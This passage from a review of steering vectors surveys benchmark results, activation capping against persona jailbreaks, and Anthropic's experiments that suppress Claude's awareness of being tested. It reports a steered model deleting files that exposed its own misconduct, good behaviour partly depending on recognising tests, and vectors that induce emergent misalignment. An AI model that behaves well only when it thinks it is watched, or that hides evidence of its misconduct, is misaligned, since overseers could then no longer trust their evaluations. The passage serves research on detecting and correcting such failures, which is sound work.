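| Optimized on target texts, fixed strength | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| Optimized on target texts, varied strength | 0.663 | 0.788 |
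| Optimized on target texts, learned strength | 0.736 | 0.821 |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.217 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 |
| Preference pairs, learned strength, four prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 |

This overturns the original AxBench ranking. The vector that came last had been trained at a fixed strength of 1, a practice that Bao and colleagues trace to the 2022 paper. When Wu, Yu and colleagues varied the strength at random during training and searched more widely for good settings, vectors with the same basic objective scored more than twice as high as the difference of means. Preference pairs added a smaller improvement. On Gemma 3 27B, they raised the score from 1.228 to 1.269, while prompting scored 1.547.

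The comparison is still not quite fair to contrastive vectors. Their scores come from the first AxBench paper, while the optimized vectors have been improved twice since. Xenos and colleagues removed shared directions from contrastive vectors, which raised the vectors' AxBench score on Gemma-2-9B from 0.48 to 0.84. They used a different layer, 50 concepts and another judge, and tested no optimized vectors, so 0.84 can't be compared directly with 0.905. But much of the gap may come from using a crude average to compute contrastive vectors.

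A vector can also score high on steering while seriously damaging the model's other abilities. Bao and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B a short version of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The model solved 93 per cent of the problems without steering, 8.6 per cent with a vector optimized on target texts and 4.2 per cent with one trained on preference pairs. When they added the preference-trained vector only at the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, the model solved 66.8 per cent. When they used a prompt asking for the concept instead of a vector, it solved 88.6 per cent. They did not run this test on contrastive vectors, so it is unclear whether those would do less damage for the same amount of steering.

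### Targets, data and the model's own concepts

Which method works better depends largely on the target. AxBench tests whether a concept appears in the text, which suits optimized vectors because they are trained on texts that contain the concept. A disposition such as corrigibility is harder to specify with examples, because no set of answers covers everything a corrigible model would do. Optimizing a vector to make the chosen answers more likely may leave the model's other behavior unchanged. Contrasts between prompts can describe the disposition more broadly, but the treasure question shows that the model may not adopt what a prompt describes.

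The evidence on how much the amount of data matters is mixed. Dunefsky and Cohan trained a vector on only one example, but needed more examples to test whether it worked. Contrastive vectors can also work with little data, and in Li's experiments the gain in truthfulness levelled off early as examples were added. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), however, reports that larger sets of contrasting examples allowed stronger steering before the text became incoherent.

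The choice of examples can matter more than their number. Bodin and colleagues computed refusal vectors from seven datasets, with 256 examples from each, and measured how often a vector could change the model's response in the intended direction at some strength. On Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, the vectors succeeded 73 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset. The best dataset was part of the model's own finetuning data. Where representative contrasts like these exist, averaging them is a sensible first attempt and takes little compute. Optimization is easiest to justify where they don't exist, but AxBench shows that it can also be worthwhile with 72 examples on each side.

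A successful vector may not reveal a concept that the model uses. A contrastive vector at least comes from activations that occur when the model reads real text, whereas an optimized vector can push the model into states it might never reach on its own. Dunefsky and Cohan found that vectors trained on different examples of the same behaviour pointed in almost unrelated directions. For refusal, points between two such vectors worked as well as the vectors themselves by the measure used in training. Because many different vectors can produce the same behaviour, it is hard to call any one of them the model's concept of refusal.

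Better evidence would be a direction that detects a concept in text the model reads and produces the concept when added to the model's activations. In the original AxBench results, the difference of means was the best detector but steered poorly. ReFT-r1, which learns a single vector for both tasks, detected concepts almost as well and steered far better. So an optimized vector can still reflect what the model represents, provided that the objective trains it to detect the concept as well as steer.

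## What steering vectors can and cannot do for AI safety

In the 2022 recovery experiments, Subramani's team knew which sentence they wanted and could check the output against it word for word. A vector meant to make a model more honest has no target sentence to match, and it has to work in situations that nobody wrote down in advance, where nobody can check every answer. Recovering a sentence shows that a vector can make a frozen model produce one known output, which is a much narrower result than changing a general trait.

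Subramani and colleagues did not present their method as a safety tool. In their ethics statement, they list removing offensive content as a possible use, but warn that the method does not guarantee this, even when someone uses it to turn toxic text into harmless text. It can also reproduce the model's existing biases, and people could misuse it to generate toxic text. They advise addressing those biases first and recommend against using the technology in high-stakes settings.

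Turner's team was more hopeful a year later, in May 2023, when they suspected that adding vectors could change a network's goals while it runs. But a language model's goals are much harder to observe than the path their earlier network took through a maze. The more convincing safety results since then have come from narrower tasks.

### Keeping a model close to its usual behaviour

Developers train a chat model to play one character, a helpful assistant, but the model can still play many others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved away from the assistant. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, studied three open models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, with 27 to 70 billion weights. Each model answered 240 questions in 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, and also as its usual assistant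 character. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the assistant answers minus the average for the role answers, so it is a contrastive vector.

Lu and colleagues first used the axis to monitor simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away when the user talked through emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about the model's awareness. In a separate test on Qwen, harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end and more common further away. The correlation was only moderate, because the distance does not show which character the model has moved towards. The angel and demon characters are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as a demon.

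To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues used a method called activation capping. Unlike the addition of a fixed vector, capping changes an activation h only if its position along the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h_capped = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If the threshold is 10 and an activation measures 7, the method adds 3v, which brings it up to 10. An activation that measures 12 stays as it is. The team set the threshold close to the assistant's own average and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

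They tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These told the model to adopt a persona likely to comply and then asked for something harmful. Without capping, between 65 and 89 per cent of them succeeded, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful answers from Qwen and Llama by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. In Bao's experiments, by contrast, a vector that was always on removed most of Gemma's ability to solve school mathematics problems.

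Even so, if 65 per cent of attacks succeed at first, a 60 per cent cut means 26 per cent still succeed. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and threshold based on results from these same tests, so the figures may be a little optimistic. They did try the chosen settings on separate conversations. In one, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts in a simulated distressed user, and capping mitigated this.

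Capping keeps a model close to its assistant character, so it can only be as good as that character. Lu and colleagues warn that this character may have unwanted associations, and capping would keep the model closer to those too.

### Testing what good behaviour depends on

Developers can also use steering to make a model behave worse. A model may do well in a safety test because it recognizes the test, in which case the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an attempt to check for this. Anthropic gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence against itself. The model took no misaligned action in any of them, but in more than 80 it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

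Anthropic then chose 14 vectors that might represent this awareness and steered the model away from each in turn, at every token. Ten were directions from sparse autoencoders, with labels such as "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four were contrastive vectors from pairs of prompts, much as in ActAdd. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

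All 14 vectors made Claude mention tests less often. With some of them, it also began to misbehave, in at most 8 or 9 per cent of the scenarios. In one scenario, Claude refused to delete files that would have exposed its misconduct, but deleted them when steered. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the scenarios without steering.

Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so as a control Anthropic also steered with ten random directions from the sparse autoencoders, at the same strength as the chosen ones. The random directions reduced the model's talk of tests less than the chosen ones did, and caused no misaligned actions. The control is weaker for the four vectors from prompt pairs, one of which caused the file deletion, because Anthropic did not scale those to the same length. Anthropic acknowledges that this steering may have damaged the model's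 reasoning, and that the vectors might mix awareness of tests with good behaviour.

The effect also depended on the test. Steering led to misaligned actions in one or a few of 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and to none in a test about financial crime. In longer simulated conversations, the extra misbehaviour was mostly compliance with harmful instructions, and Claude did not start pursuing harmful goals unprompted.

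Anthropic concludes that Claude's good behaviour depends partly on recognizing tests. An unreliable vector for suppressing that recognition can still help developers test the model. If the steered model deletes files in one of 100 scenarios, developers learn that it may misbehave when it doesn't recognize a test, even if the vector has no effect in the other 99. They learn less if its behaviour never changes, because the vector may not have suppressed the recognition.

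Results like these can also be hard to interpret. *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes findings from similar experiments that Anthropic ran on that model. Suppressing the model's awareness of tests modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects otherwise. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests, or that it may recognize misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested, which it would also do in real use. Mowshowitz remarks that it should not be so difficult to find out which explanation is right.

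### Why a vector works on one input and not on another

A vector that developers rely on as a safeguard has to work on nearly every input. The behaviour scores for CAA were averages, which can rise even if the vector backfires on many questions. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues were the first to look at each question separately. They applied CAA to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that showed the behaviour at each strength, then fitted a straight line through the seven values. A downward slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect, and on several datasets almost half of the questions had one.

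The answer format explained part of this. Tan and colleagues had made sure that the desired answer was A as often as B, but some vectors still worked better when it was A and others when it was B. The same happened with "Yes" and "No". The vectors usually still worked when the prompt changed, but less well if the new prompt had already changed the model's behaviour. Tan and colleagues consider this a problem because people often want to steer a model towards behaviour it does not normally show.

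Both models are now old, and the test measured only the choice between two answers. Later researchers have tried to predict when steering will fail. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined CAA vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets and found two warning signs in the examples used to compute them. Steering was less reliable if the differences between positive and negative activations pointed in many directions from pair to pair. It was also less reliable if the positive and negative activations overlapped along the vector. A measure called the discriminability index captures this overlap:

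d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2).

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the positive and negative examples along the vector, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the two groups hardly overlap. If both standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily.

Braun suggests that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Rewriting the examples did not help much, since seven types of prompt gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

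Researchers usually have to try many layers to find a good one for steering. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, used d′ to narrow this search on three newer models with 8 or 9 billion weights. Trying only the three layers with the highest d′ kept a median of 97 per cent of the best possible improvement on multiple-choice questions, and took 15 test runs instead of 110. The method worked nearly as well for free text.

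Hundia and colleagues also tried to predict from the activations whether steering would succeed on a particular input. The predictions worked for multiple-choice datasets with a high d′ but were inconsistent for free text. Developers can therefore find a good layer with little compute, but they still cannot tell which conversations the vector will fail in.

### What else a vector can carry

Tan's results raise the possibility that a vector encodes the answer format instead of the behaviour. Gao, Peng and colleagues (*What Does Activation Steering Control?*, 2026) tested this directly on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They used NormBank, a collection of social situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. When they computed the CAA vectors, A always stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters stood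 for.

Suppose a vector is meant to move the model from "taboo" to "expected", and A now stands for expected and C for normal. A vector that encodes the meaning should make A more likely, while one that encodes the old letter should make C more likely. The table shows how far steering moved the models towards the meaning and towards the old letter, averaged over the four models and three such vectors for each. Each number is the change in the gap between the log probabilities of two answers, minus the effect of random vectors of the same length.

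| What A, B and C stand for in the test | Shift towards the old letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The shift towards the old letter was larger every time the letters changed. Anyone who tested the vectors only with the original letters would have seen a shift of 4.63 and might have concluded that the models had changed their judgement of social norms.

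This does not happen with every vector. On Social Chemistry 101, which contains judgements of everyday actions, the vectors followed the meaning rather than the letters. On a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, they did follow the letters overall, although Qwen was an exception. The NormBank vectors were especially prone to this problem because Gao's team did not vary the letters when computing them. Mixing the letters, as Tan's team did, is an obvious precaution, but their results show that it does not remove every bias.

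Gao and colleagues also tried the published CAA vectors on Llama 2 Chat. The refusal vector made the refusing answer much more likely in multiple-choice questions but did not increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy vector increased sycophancy in free text but did not make the sycophantic answer much more likely in multiple-choice questions. The refusal result disagrees with the open-ended ratings Panickssery's team reported. Gao and colleagues recommend that researchers change the answer labels, compare each vector with random vectors of the same length, and judge free text separately before saying what a vector controls.

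A vector can also carry harmful behavior. Finetuning a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples, such as insecure code, sometimes makes it harmful in unrelated areas too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), who are not the BiPO team, asked whether a steering vector can have the same effect.

Researchers finetuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and gave 6,000 programming requests to both the original and the finetuned model. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations to get a steering vector, and added it to the original model. They then tested the models on two standard sets of harmful requests unrelated to code, and counted the answers that were both harmful and coherent. The original model gave almost none. The rates were 20 and 29 per cent for the finetuned model, and 23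 and 35 per cent for the original model with the vector. Across six open models, steering produced rates between 11 and 62 per cent.

The share of harmful answers depended heavily on the vector's strength. In one series of tests on Qwen3.5-27B, 0.3 per cent of answers were harmful at a strength of 1 and 37 per cent at 2.5. At a strength of 5 none were, but only because almost all the answers had become incoherent. A developer who counted only harmful answers could wrongly conclude that the model was safe at that strength.

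Cao and colleagues built these vectors from a model they had deliberately made unsafe, so the experiment does not show that ordinary steering has this effect. Vectors from secure finetuning caused no comparable increase, and the team says steering is not inherently unsafe. The two sets of requests also mainly test whether a model still refuses. Earlier work on emergent misalignment had distinguished loss of refusal from broader misalignment, since a misaligned model can still refuse direct requests for harm.

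There is also some evidence of accidental harm. Cao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Xiong and others in which vectors with harmless purposes, such as making a model answer in a fixed data format, made jailbreaks more successful. Cao and colleagues recommend testing the model's safety with its steering vectors switched on, because testing the weights alone would miss any harm the vectors cause.

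### Reading activations without changing them

Subramani has since used models' internal states for purposes other than steering. *MICE for CATs*, a 2025 paper by Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, deals with agents, which are models that act by calling tools such as other programs. The method estimates how likely a call is to be correct before the agent makes it. It turns the activations at each intermediate layer into text with the model's output head and measures how similar each result is to the final output. A small classifier then uses these similarities to produce the estimate.

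On a tool-calling test with Llama 3 models, these estimates matched the true success rates at least as well as the baseline methods' estimates did. Using them to decide whether to make a call also scored better on a measure that weighs the benefit of a correct call against the harm of a wrong one. The paper presents this as a way to make agents both useful and safe. Unlike steering, the method reads the model's activations without changing them, so it cannot cause the side effects that Cao's and Bao's teams found, though a poor estimate can still lead to a bad decision about a tool call.
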